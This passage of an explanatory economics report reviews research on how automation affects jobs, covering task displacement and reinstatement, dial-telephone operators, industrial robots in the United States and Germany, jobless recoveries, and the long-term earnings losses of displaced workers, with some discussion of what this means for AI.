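Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, but depositing cheques by phone gives customers less reason to visit a branch. Bessen's rule covers only the first case, because it assumes that no close substitute for the product is getting cheaper or better.

The story is still part of the debate about AI. The chief economist of the investment firm Vanguard argued in Fortune (2026) that cash machines threatened mid-career tellers in the 1980s much less than many forecasts suggested. That seems right, since a teller aged 40 in 1985 would have turned 65 in 2010, when the decline in teller jobs was just starting to speed up. But someone who became a teller at 22 in 2005 would have been only 42 in 2025, after the occupation had lost more than a third of its jobs.

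### Moving tasks from people to machines

Bessen's rule treats technology as something that makes workers faster. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used a model in which making anything requires many tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation adds to the tasks that machines can do. It affects the demand for labour in two opposite ways, and the creation of new tasks affects it in a third:

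- The displacement effect lowers demand for labour because machines now do some of the work, so a smaller share of the product's value goes to workers.
- The productivity effect raises demand because lower costs increase output and spending, and people still do the remaining tasks.
- The reinstatement effect raises demand because new tasks appear in which people have the advantage.

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the people it replaces. Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, and each costs $10 when a person does it. The industry sells 1,000 units a day at $100 each and pays 1,000 workers $100 a day. A machine takes over two of the ten tasks.

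| | Cost of one unit | Workers if elasticity is 1 | Workers if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all ten tasks | $100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Machine does two tasks for $9.50 each | $99 | 808 | 816 |
| Machine does two tasks for $2 each | $84 | 952 | 1,134 |

Each machine takes over a fifth of the work. The expensive one saves customers only a dollar, so sales barely grow and nearly a fifth of the jobs disappear, even when demand is elastic. The cheap one is far better technology, yet it eliminates fewer jobs or even adds some. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the expensive one "so-so" technologies. A firm will install such a machine if it saves any money, because the firm does not bear the losses of the workers it lets go.

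The table leaves out the people who build the machines and any jobs created when the machines' owners spend their income. It also holds wages fixed. If the displaced workers accept lower pay, employers will hire more of them, but that would be a poor recovery.

In the model, new tasks that only people can do always raise both the demand for labour and labour's share of income. In the second row, customers might start to want a version of the product that needs two such tasks, such as fitting it to each buyer. If they buy just as many units at the higher price, employment returns to about 1,010.

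### American labour demand before and after 1987

Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate how large each effect had been in the United States. They measured labour demand as total pay divided by population, which rises with either employment or wages. An industry's total pay equals the value of its output times the share that goes to workers. They adjusted changes in that share for the relative cost of labour and machines, and treated the rest as a change in how tasks were divided between people and machines. They counted a fall in people's share of an industry's tasks over a five-year period as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

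| Effect on labour demand, per cent a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |

Before 1987, new tasks raised demand for workers almost exactly as much as automation reduced it, and labour demand grew about as fast as productivity. After 1987, machines took over tasks faster, especially in manufacturing, and new tasks appeared more slowly. The difference between the two effects, 0.35 points a year, adds up to a loss of about 10 per cent over thirty years.

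Slower productivity growth took about 0.86 percentage points a year off the growth of labour demand, compared with 0.34 points for the change in the balance of tasks. This fits the idea that much recent automation has been "so-so", meaning that it replaces workers without raising productivity much, though productivity growth could also have slowed for reasons unrelated to automation.

The estimates are indirect, because nobody observed the tasks themselves. The method would record displacement if companies gained market power and kept more of their revenue as profit, since workers' share would fall, or if they moved their most labour-intensive work abroad. If an industry automated some tasks and created others within the same five years, the two effects would partly cancel out, so the method probably understates both.

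### New kinds of work since 1940

Job titles are a more direct way to look for new tasks. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of an index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the jobs people report. Each edition lists about 35,000 job titles. When Census staff see a title several times and can't match it to an existing one, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. They added "airplane designer" for the 1950 edition, "artificial intelligence specialist" for 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" for 2018.

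Autor and colleagues then removed titles that were only new names for old work. They did not count "software applications developer", for instance, because the index already had "software developer". A title qualified only if it added a specialism, a method or tool, or a training requirement.

Researchers estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of work added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production jobs. These figures are approximate because the Census does not publish the number of people with each job title. The researchers assumed that if a third of the titles in an occupation were new, a third of its workers held them. When they checked this against individual records from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than proportional, so 60 per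 cent may be too high.

The figure also doesn't mean that new technology created 60 per cent of today's jobs. Some solar electricians would have had other electrical work if nobody had invented solar panels. Many new job titles, such as "sommelier" and "drama therapist", have more to do with changing tastes and incomes than with machines.

#### Inventions that add work and inventions that replace it

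To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's job titles and with a description of its workers' daily tasks. They classed a patent as augmenting if it resembled the job titles, which indicate what the workers produce, and as automating if it resembled the task description. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmenting for beauty workers, and a 1976 patent for processing mail automatically counted as automating for mail handlers.

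The same invention can automate work in one occupation and augment it in another. Patents for storing confidential information, for example, augmented the work of computer scientists and automated the work of billing clerks. Occupations with many patents of one kind usually had many of the other, so the researchers had to rely on occupations with more of one kind than the other to separate the two effects.

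Occupations with 10 per cent more augmenting patents gained new job titles about 1.8 per cent faster over a decade. Automating patents showed no such link once the researchers accounted for augmenting ones. Employment and total pay grew in occupations with more augmentation and shrank in those with more automation. To test whether the inventions caused these changes, the researchers used breakthroughs from twenty years earlier to predict later patents, and the results held.

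New work seems to come from inventions that augment workers, not from those that automate their tasks. If so, this seriously weakens the idea that automation creates replacement jobs by itself, and a period with a lot of automation and little augmentation could produce few new jobs. However, patent wording is only a rough guide to what an invention does at work. An invention whose patent mentions an occupation's product might still reduce the number of people needed to make it.

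A fall in demand can reduce the creation of new kinds of work as well as the number of jobs. Occupations that faced more competition from Chinese imports after 1990 gained new job titles more slowly, while those that benefited from changes in the population's age mix gained them faster.

New work has also moved away from the people whom automation displaced. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has mostly been in highly paid professional jobs, with a smaller share in low-paid services. For people without a college education, most of the decline in new middle-paid work coincided with growth in low-paid personal and health care jobs. So a country could regain as many jobs as it lost even if many former factory workers never found work with comparable pay.

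Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Autor and colleagues found signs that the balance has worsened. Automation seems to have reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not strengthened to match. They warned that their measures were too imprecise to be sure. Still, the shared result is more believable because Acemoglu and Restrepo studied changes in workers' share of income, while Autor and colleagues used very different evidence, from job titles and patents.

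### Growing firms in shrinking industries

A firm that automates may hire more people while its industry loses jobs, because it can take customers from its rivals. Suppose three firms each employ 100 people, who make 10 units each. Firm A buys machines that double its output per worker, then cuts its price.

| | Units before | Workers before | Units after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 1,000 | 100 | 2,400 | 120 |
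| Firm B | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 40 |
| Firm C | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 40 |
| Industry | 3,000 | 300 | 3,200 | 200 |

In this example, Firm A can truthfully say it automated and then hired 20 people, even though the industry sold only about 7 per cent more and lost a third of its jobs. Demand for one firm's product is much more elastic than demand for the whole industry's because customers switch easily between similar firms.

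This can badly distort the results of a study that compares firms. Employment rose by 20 per cent at the firm that automated and fell by 60 per cent at the others, so a simple difference-in-differences estimate would show automation raising employment by 80 percentage points. The comparison firms don't show what would have happened without the machines, because the machines caused them to shrink. Firms that were already growing may also be more likely to buy machines. Studies of industrial robots face both problems.

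When one industry loses jobs, the economy as a whole need not. If people spend less on steel because it is cheap, they have more money for restaurants and health care. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that focuses on workers, argues that jobs elsewhere can more than make up for losses in one sector, provided that total spending holds up. Total spending may fall in a deep recession.

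In American data up to 2015, job growth in the rest of the economy more than made up for the roughly 5 million jobs that manufacturing lost over three decades, according to Bessen. Jobs in the broad occupational groups that used computers most also grew faster than the labour force. But growth in a broad group can hide a lot of disruption within it. Desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers and increased the number of graphic designers, and a typographer could not necessarily do graphic design. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, concluded that automation might not cause mass unemployment but could still force workers into disruptive moves to new industries and occupations.

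### No guarantee of recovery

This evidence largely describes the past and doesn't guarantee that demand for workers will return. The productivity effect can be too small to make up for displacement, and new tasks don't necessarily appear as fast as machines take over old ones. The American estimates show that displacement outpaced reinstatement from 1987 to 2017.

Bessen said much the same about AI, warning that there was "no guarantee" it would serve markets like those for cloth, steel and cars. In Bessen's view, demand was most likely to be elastic where AI met large needs that people could not yet afford to satisfy. Bessen also limited the argument to the next 10 or 20 years, partly because cheap AI could eventually saturate even those markets. Evidence about software itself is needed to determine whether demand for it is that elastic.

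The theory is most useful as a guide to which data to check. If prices have not fallen, or sales have hardly grown, there is little reason to expect the productivity effect to bring jobs back. If sales have risen sharply but employers still aren't hiring, people must be doing a smaller share of the work.

A larger problem is that the historical evidence comes almost entirely from partial automation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. This is less reassuring than it seems, because an occupation can survive with very few workers. "Computer programmer" is still an official category, though it has lost more than four-fifths of its jobs since 2000. Bessen expected automation by AI to remain partial for a decade or two because the AI of 2018 failed at many of the tasks that make up a job,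 but those failures are a poor basis for predictions about much more capable systems.

Employment can grow for decades under partial automation and then collapse when automation becomes complete, so past job growth doesn't show that jobs are safe. In the ten-task example, suppose machines do nine of the tasks for $2 each and the elasticity is 2. The price falls from $100 to $28, sales rise almost 13-fold, and employment grows from 1,000 to about 1,280, although people now do only one task in ten. If a machine can then do the last task too, employment falls to zero, however much customers buy.

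When machines take over existing tasks, new tasks could still provide work, but only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. In the past, people usually kept a new task for years because engineers had to design a machine to do it. A machine that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would remove that delay, so new tasks could keep appearing without creating many jobs.

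## Do jobs return in the occupations and places that were automated?

Automated jobs have mostly not returned, but total local employment has sometimes recovered. When American cities switched to dial telephones, young women starting work were about as likely to have a job as before, but many existing operators moved to lower-paid work or stopped working. Industrial robots reduced total employment in the American areas most exposed to them. In Germany, new service jobs roughly made up for the factory jobs that robots replaced, and most of this shift occurred among young people starting work.

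The evidence comes from studies of whole cities and regions, which count both the jobs lost at rival firms and the jobs gained in other local industries. The main problem with comparing firms is that it misses these changes.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. Its operators, nearly all of them women, connected each call by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. Manual switching became harder to run as the network grew, since the thousandth subscriber on an exchange added 999 possible connections. Mechanical switches let callers connect themselves by turning a dial. According to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), inventors developed the technology in the 1880s, but AT&T started installing it only in the late 1910s and finished the change nearly a century after the invention.

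Dial telephones spread slowly across the country, but each city switched suddenly. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Lowell in the 1930 census therefore gives some idea of what Lawrence would have looked like without dial telephones. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) makes this kind of comparison for 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. It uses the full census returns from 1910 to 1940 and concentrates on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who held most of the operator jobs.

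Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross allowed cities of different sizes to follow different trends. They also checked that, before the switch, employment, marriage and schooling had been changing at similar rates in both groups of cities.

After a city switched, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover. The lost jobs were about 2 per cent of all jobs young women in this group held. Most operators stayed for only a few years, so 10 to 15 per cent of the generations most affected may have lost a possible first job.

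The national totals hid most of this.

| Telephone operators in the US | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the telephone industry | 134,630 | 182,040 | 152,700 |
| Of these, young white American-born women | about 92,000 | about 108,000 | about 42,000 |
| On private switchboards in other industries | 5,740 | 22,830 | 41,170 |

There were more telephone operators in 1940 than in 1920, even though dial service had reached more than half of the network. The network had grown, many exchanges were still manual, and hotels and offices had hired operators for their own switchboards. But employers had largely stopped hiring young women as operators.

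#### What young women did instead

Young women's overall employment rate hardly changed after a switch, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. Among those with jobs, restaurant and secretarial work grew.

| Change in share of working women, percentage points | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
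| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Secretarial work paid about as much as operating a switchboard, but restaurant work paid less, so the youngest women were the most likely to end up in worse jobs. Based on the usual pay in each occupation, their jobs paid about 2 per cent less on average after a switch.

The employment result has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, and the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 per cent of all young women in the group, so the data only narrowly count against the possibility that none of the lost jobs was replaced. The growth in particular occupations is better evidence. The restaurant share rose by 0.81 points for the whole age group, compared with the rise of about 0.06 points that would be expected if the would-be operators had spread across other occupations in proportion to each occupation's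 size.

Cheaper or quicker telephone calls do not explain the new jobs. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after a switch to dialling, which saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as when a doctor hired a stenographer to take notes on patients. They read this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They saw no such pattern in restaurant work. Falling pay could also have encouraged hiring. They found no sign that pay fell, but their data can't rule out a drop of up to 10 per cent.

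Young women's employment did fall after a switch to automation in the cities that suffered most in the first years of the Great Depression. The results were also worse in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly hired men. Displaced workers need other employers who can hire them.

#### What happened to the operators themselves

Women are hard to follow through old censuses because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that users of the genealogy site FamilySearch had already linked to census records. They compared operators' outcomes ten years later with those of similar working women from the same neighbourhood, and checked whether the gap was different in cities that had automated.

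Automation cut an operator's chance of still having the job ten years later by 8 percentage points, or about a third, though most would have left by then anyway. Operators over 25, who had been the most likely to make a career of it, were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, about one in ten was in a lower-paid occupation because of automation. Few found other work at the telephone company or on a private switchboard. Older operators were also more likely to move away.

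These results measure pay by the typical earnings in each woman's occupation, so they don't capture pay cuts within an occupation. A small government survey from the time supports the results. Of 78 operators displaced in two cities, 51 had work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. But many of the 51 had been unemployed first and were earning less.

This evidence is unusually clean because the machine did exactly what the operators had done and the date of each changeover is known. But the case is also favourable to displaced workers, because operators held a small share of jobs and other kinds of office work were expanding. If a technology took over many kinds of office work at once, the people it displaced would have fewer other jobs to move into.

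### Industrial robots in the United States

Robots that weld, paint and assemble spread through many factories at once, and nobody recorded how many each town had. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated this from the industries in each area:

exposure to robots = sum, over all industries, of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

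Suppose car makers add 50 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. An area with 20 per cent of its jobs in car making then has an exposure of 10 robots per thousand workers, and an area with 2 per cent has an exposure of 1.

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this calculation to 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. They used each zone's industries from before robots became common. They predicted American adoption from the spread of robots in European industries, so that events specific to American firms would not drive the result.

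Acemoglu and Restrepo found that between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with areas that had no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. The loss is so large partly because factory workers who lost their jobs or took pay cuts spent less, which led local shops, builders and personal services to cut jobs too. The researchers found no clear job gains in other occupations, and even people with master's degrees did not benefit.

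The national loss was probably smaller, because robots also made goods cheaper for people in the rest of the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at about 3.3 jobs per robot, but this figure depends on a model of how areas trade with one another, so it is less certain than the local estimate.

Areas exposed to robots had not been declining faster than others between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that the robots were installed in places that were already declining. The result also holds without Detroit, the most exposed area.

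Some evidence suggests that jobs came back. Over the longer period from 1990 to 2014, one robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.25 points, compared with 0.39 over the shorter period, but lowered wages by 1.13 per cent, compared with 0.77. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that some employment returned as pay fell. If so, the areas regained jobs partly because hiring there became cheaper. But the two employment estimates are close enough that chance could explain much of the difference.

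### Industrial robots in Germany

German industry used far more robots than American industry. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied nearly the same method to data from 402 German areas for 1994 to 2014 and reached a different conclusion about total employment.

| Effect of one robot on local jobs | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
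|---|---|---|
| All jobs | about −6 | +0.3 |
| Factory jobs | fell | −1.7 |
| Other jobs | fell in construction, retail and personal services | +2.0 |

The German total is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A loss of six jobs per robot falls outside even the wider of the two margins of error that can be calculated from the paper, about four jobs either way. The split between factories and services is less certain, because neither the loss of 1.7 factory jobs nor the gain of 2.0 service jobs is statistically significant on its own by the stricter of the paper's two tests.

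Nearly all the new jobs were in services for other businesses, such as computing, cleaning and security. Some of these jobs may not have been new. If a car factory hands its cleaning to a contractor, the cleaners are counted under services instead of manufacturing, even though their work is the same. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that German companies were outsourcing more during this period and that robots may have sped this up.

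#### Who did the adjusting

German social security records follow people from job to job, so Dauth and colleagues could split the change in employment by where the workers had been in 1994.

| Change in jobs for each extra robot per thousand workers, per cent | Factories | Other employers |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the sector, still at the same workplace | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Already in the sector, now at another workplace | −0.25 | −0.04 |
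| Started work after 1994 | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| Everyone else | −0.14 | +0.24 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

Young people who would otherwise have started in factories account for just over half of the fall in factory jobs and nearly four-fifths of the job growth elsewhere. They began their careers in services because factories were hiring less, and most did not lose an existing job to robots.

Factory workers in exposed areas became more likely to stay with their employer. Three-quarters of that extra employment came from workers moving to a different occupation at the same plant, usually one with better pay and less routine work. The overall effect on young people is harder to judge. In exposed areas, more of them had university degrees and fewer had apprenticeships, and Dauth and colleagues think they could have gained in the long run.

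### Why the American and German results differ

Robots replaced factory workers in both Germany and the United States, though the displacement was about half as large in Germany. The bigger difference is that other local employers expanded in Germany and shrank in the United States.

One likely reason is that German employers found it harder to dismiss people. Unions were strong, and works councils, which represent employees inside a company, could negotiate to prevent mass layoffs. In German areas with above-average union membership, the loss of factory jobs was about a third as large as in other areas, though these estimates are imprecise and unionised areas may differ in other ways. Workers who keep their jobs also keep spending, so German towns with new robots may have avoided the fall in local trade that followed in American ones.

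German exports may also have helped. Most of the gain in service jobs was linked to robots in car making, and German car makers sell much of their output abroad. A company with a large market can expand more when its costs fall, and it then buys more from local suppliers. Nobody has tested these explanations directly against each other.

Both studies compare more exposed areas with less exposed ones, so neither would detect an effect that was the same everywhere.

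### Routine jobs disappeared in recessions

American employment has recovered much more slowly from recent recessions than from earlier ones. Jaimovich and Siu measured the change in employment relative to population in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012), which they revised with newer data in 2018.

| Year the recession ended | 1970 | 1975 | 1982 | 1991 | 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
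| Months until employment stopped falling | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| Months until half the lost employment was back | 27 | 23 | 10 | 38 | Never | Not by 2017 |
| Months until half the lost output was back | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 15 |

Jaimovich and Siu traced the slow recoveries to routine occupations, in which people follow well-defined procedures. These include factory machine operators, secretaries, bank tellers and sales staff. Routine occupations made up about 56 per cent of American employment in 1982 and 42 per cent in 2017.

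Routine employment per head fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2017. Jaimovich and Siu found that 88 per cent of the fall came during recessions or within six months of them, although those months make up about a fifth of the period. Routine employment dropped by 6.2 per cent in the two years around the end of the 2001 recession and by 11.3 per cent around the end of the next one. It did not recover after either recession, while other occupations either kept growing or recovered quickly.

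Groshen and Potter suspected in 2003 that lasting structural change explained the slow recovery from the 2001 recession. Jaimovich and Siu had 14 more years of data, and their results support this explanation. They argue that recessions permanently destroy routine jobs and that the people who held them need time to move into different kinds of work. A company may also find it easier to reorganise when business is slow, because it loses fewer sales then.

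The timing does not prove that automation caused the job losses. Imports and offshoring also replaced routine work, and a company could use a recession to move a factory abroad or to automate it. Employment per head is also a strict measure of recovery, because it can fall as the population ages even if the number of jobs does not. The occupational groups are broad, too. Jaimovich and Siu class computer programmers as non-routine, yet programming jobs have declined in both expansions and recessions.

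#### A test that ignores what people do at work

Gaggl and Kaufmann (2019), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, used a statistical model to sort 21 groups of occupations by how their employment rose and fell together from 1976 to 2013, without first deciding which jobs were routine. The model produced two clusters that closely matched the usual routine and non-routine groups.

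| Average growth per quarter, per cent | Before about 1990 | After about 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs, in expansions | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Routine jobs, in recessions | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| Non-routine jobs, in expansions | +1.06 | +0.54 |
| Non-routine jobs, in recessions | +0.40 | +0.23 |

Gaggl and Kaufmann calculated that employment would have recovered significantly faster after all three recent recessions if the earlier growth rates had continued. This supports Jaimovich and Siu's account, but growth in non-routine jobs also halved during expansions, so routine work only partly explains the slower recoveries. The model is not independent evidence that the change happened in 1990, because Gaggl and Kaufmann allowed only one break and set the model up with that date in mind.

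#### Employers asked for more skills

In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared online job advertisements across American metropolitan areas before and after the recession of 2007–09. Employers raised their skill requirements more in the areas that the recession hit harder, and the requirements were still higher at the end of 2015.

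Skill requirements stayed higher for years after the recession ended. Employers can be choosier when many people are out of work, but that would more easily explain a temporary rise. Hershbein and Kahn also found that investment in equipment rose more in areas where skill requirements rose more, which fits the idea that employers had reorganised around new technology. Some of the people who lost jobs in those areas may therefore not have qualified for the jobs that came back, although employers may still hire someone who lacks some of the skills they list.

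### Other countries and earlier decades

Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Jobless Recoveries*, studied 17 developed countries and found that, outside the United States, employment did not recover more slowly from recent recessions than from earlier ones. Industries there with more routine work also did no worse than others. Routine work has declined in these countries too, so they should also have had slow recoveries if technology causes them.

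However, Gaggl and Kaufmann report that Jaimovich and Siu found signs of the same link in other high-income countries, and that a separate study confirmed it for Japan. They call Jaimovich and Siu's international evidence descriptive, so it carries less weight than the American results.

Both sides could be partly right, because routine jobs can disappear outside recessions. The German robot study suggests that employers who can't easily dismiss people may shrink routine work by hiring fewer young people over many years, so the losses wouldn't be concentrated in any one recession. Neither side's evidence shows whether this possible explanation is correct.

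The pattern does not extend to the 1970s and early 1980s in the United States either. Routine occupations accounted for almost all of the net job losses in those recessions, but they began to recover within seven months. So a recession that mainly cuts routine jobs does not by itself make the losses permanent. In the telephone study, automation reduced young women's employment in the 1930s in the cities that the Depression hit hardest. The slump made recovery from automation much harder, although it did not cause the automation.

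### How long a local loss can last

The longest record of a modern shock to local jobs comes from trade, not automation. Imports from China grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s and took business from American makers of goods such as furniture and clothing. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas by how much their industries competed with those imports, and Acemoglu and Restrepo later used parts of this method to study robots.

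Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the trade shock reduced the share of people with jobs by about 1 percentage point, roughly two and a half times the effect of robots up to 2007. Import competition can also close a whole factory, while a company that buys robots usually keeps some of the workers and may grow.

Import competition levelled off around 2010, so researchers can now see how the areas it hurt have fared since. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, 2025) followed workers and areas until 2019. By then, the number of jobs in the affected areas had more than recovered, but the share of people with jobs was still depressed and manufacturing had kept shrinking. Most of the new jobs were in services such as health care, education and retail, and they went largely to young adults and immigrants. Few former factory workers took these jobs. Most stayed in the area,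 and their earnings did not fully recover.

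## Do workers displaced by technology recover?

Many displaced workers do not recover fully. American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs were still earning less than similar men up to twenty years later, and their losses averaged 1.7 years of their old pay. Losses tend to be larger when employers in the same occupation have begun to ask for skills the laid-off worker lacks. But Swedish workers whose occupations shrank over decades lost at most 2 to 5 per cent of their earnings on average. When Apple rejected the web software Flash in 2010, freelance programmers stopped working with it so quickly that hourly pay for Flash work did not fall.

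### What long-serving workers lose

The best-known estimate comes from Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, when unemployment in the west of the state was above 10 per cent. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, followed the quarterly pay of a 5 per cent sample of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. They identified people who had worked for one employer for at least six years and left between 1980 and 1986, at a time when that employer's workforce was at least 30 per cent below its late-1970s peak. Some may have resigned, but most had probably lost their jobs. The study compared these workers with long-serving workers who stayed with one employer until at least the end of 1986.

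The people who left in the last three months of 1981 show how the method works.

| Average yearly pay, 1987 dollars | 1974–79 | 1982 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in late 1981 | $21,868 | $15,669 | $19,759 |
| Stayed with one employer | $24,672 | $24,748 | $27,767 |
| Gap | $2,804 | $9,079 | $8,008 |

By 1986 the people who left were earning about $2,100 a year less than they used to, but the gap had widened by about $5,200 a year, which is the estimated loss.

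For all workers who left between 1980 and 1986, the loss in the fifth year after leaving was about 25 per cent of earlier pay, hardly less than in the third. Their pay had started to fall about three years before they left, partly because of temporary layoffs. Unemployment explains at most a quarter of the total loss. Nearly everyone in the sample had steady work within eighteen months, but at lower pay.

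Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, found something similar in Washington State after the recession of 2007–09. Hourly wages dropped when people lost their jobs and were slow to recover. Only 17 per cent of the loss came from losing employers that paid unusually well.

The Pennsylvania figure is probably too high for a typical layoff. Workers with that much seniority made up only about 18 per cent of displaced workers nationally. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) found that the loss in Connecticut was more than 30 per cent at first and no more than about 15 per cent six years later. It attributed the difference between the states to the unusually high share of displaced workers in Pennsylvania who had claimed unemployment benefits. On the other hand, Jacobson and colleagues left out about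 a quarter of the long-serving people who lost jobs, because they never again appeared on a Pennsylvania payroll. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by 15 percentage points, though some had moved away or become self-employed.

### A layoff from a $100,000 job

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used nationwide Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years for an employer with 50 or more staff, and who lost their jobs when it shrank by at least 30 per cent. They added up twenty years of lost earnings, discounting future losses by 5 per cent a year, so that $10,000 lost ten years from now counts as about $6,100 today.

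The last column of the table applies their estimates to a worker who earned $100,000 before the layoff.

| US unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss, in years of old pay | Loss on a $100,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $106,000 |
| 5–5.9% | 1.56 | $156,000 |
| 6–6.9% | 1.58 | $158,000 |
| 7–7.9% | 2.07 | $207,000 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $282,000 |
| Average of all years, 1980–2005 | 1.71 | $171,000 |

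Most of the loss comes after the first year. After a layoff in an expansion, this worker would earn about $25,000 less in the first year than if the job had lasted, and would still earn about $10,000 a year less after ten or twenty years. In a recession, the first-year loss would be about $39,000, and a loss of $15,000 to $20,000 a year would remain. The average of $171,000 understates what the average displaced man lost, because it gives every year equal weight even though more people lose their jobs in bad years.

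Women lost slightly less than men, about 1.5 years of pay. These sums are only a rough guide for a software developer, because the men in the study had earned about $45,000 a year on average, in 2000 dollars, and a technology company that lays off a tenth of its staff would not meet the definition of a mass layoff.

Employers may also lay off the people whose pay was least likely to grow, so some of the gap might have appeared without the layoffs. To check this, von Wachter and two co-authors compared everyone at firms that had mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at firms that did not. The estimated losses were very similar, even though this method removes the effect of the employer's choice of whom to dismiss. The estimates depend more on the comparison group, falling by about a quarter when it also includes people who resigned or lost jobs in smaller cuts.

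Layoffs can harm workers' health as well as their pay. Davis and von Wachter cite a study of long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania whose death rates rose by up to 100 per cent soon after a layoff, enough to shorten their lives by 1 to 1.5 years if the effect lasted. They describe this as a very bad case because Pennsylvania's recession was so deep.

### When the next job needs different skills

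None of these estimates depends on why the employer cut the job. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) concluded that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after a job loss. They used online job advertisements to measure how quickly employers in each occupation had raised their demand for computer and software skills.

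Braxton and Taska attribute 45 per cent of the earnings lost after layoffs to technology, not 45 per cent of the layoffs themselves. Suppose a shop goes bankrupt and its bookkeeper, who has kept the accounts the same way for fifteen years, looks for another bookkeeping job. The vacancies all require software the bookkeeper has never used, so he takes a clerical job at lower pay. Technology did not cause the bankruptcy, but it increased the bookkeeper's loss of earnings. Consistent with this explanation, Braxton and Taska found that their result came mainly from people who left the most exposed occupations.

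Outdated skills may not affect workers' pay until they lose their jobs. In *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be*, a preliminary study of German plant closures, Ivanov (2024) measured how much the tasks in each worker's occupation had changed since the worker entered it, and found that greater change led to larger losses after a closure. Everyone loses their job in a closure, so the results can't come from employers choosing to lay off the people with the oldest skills.

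The 45 per cent figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Occupations with fast-rising computer requirements may also have faced more offshoring, and employers don't always insist on every skill they advertise. But the American and German studies use quite different data and find an effect in the same direction.

### Employees of firms that automate

Studies of mass layoffs look at firms in trouble, but a firm that automates may be doing well. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) matched Dutch firms' spending on automation to the earnings of their individual employees. The data covered all private industries except finance from 2000 to 2016. Firms tend to spend on automation in bursts, so the researchers treated a burst as the date of automation and used differences in timing between firms to estimate its effect.

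People who already worked at the firm lost a total of 9 per cent of one year's pay over the next five years, or $9,000 on a salary of $100,000. The loss came from working fewer days. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft, found that benefits made up only part of it. Older workers, people with a mid-level education and employees of small firms lost the most.

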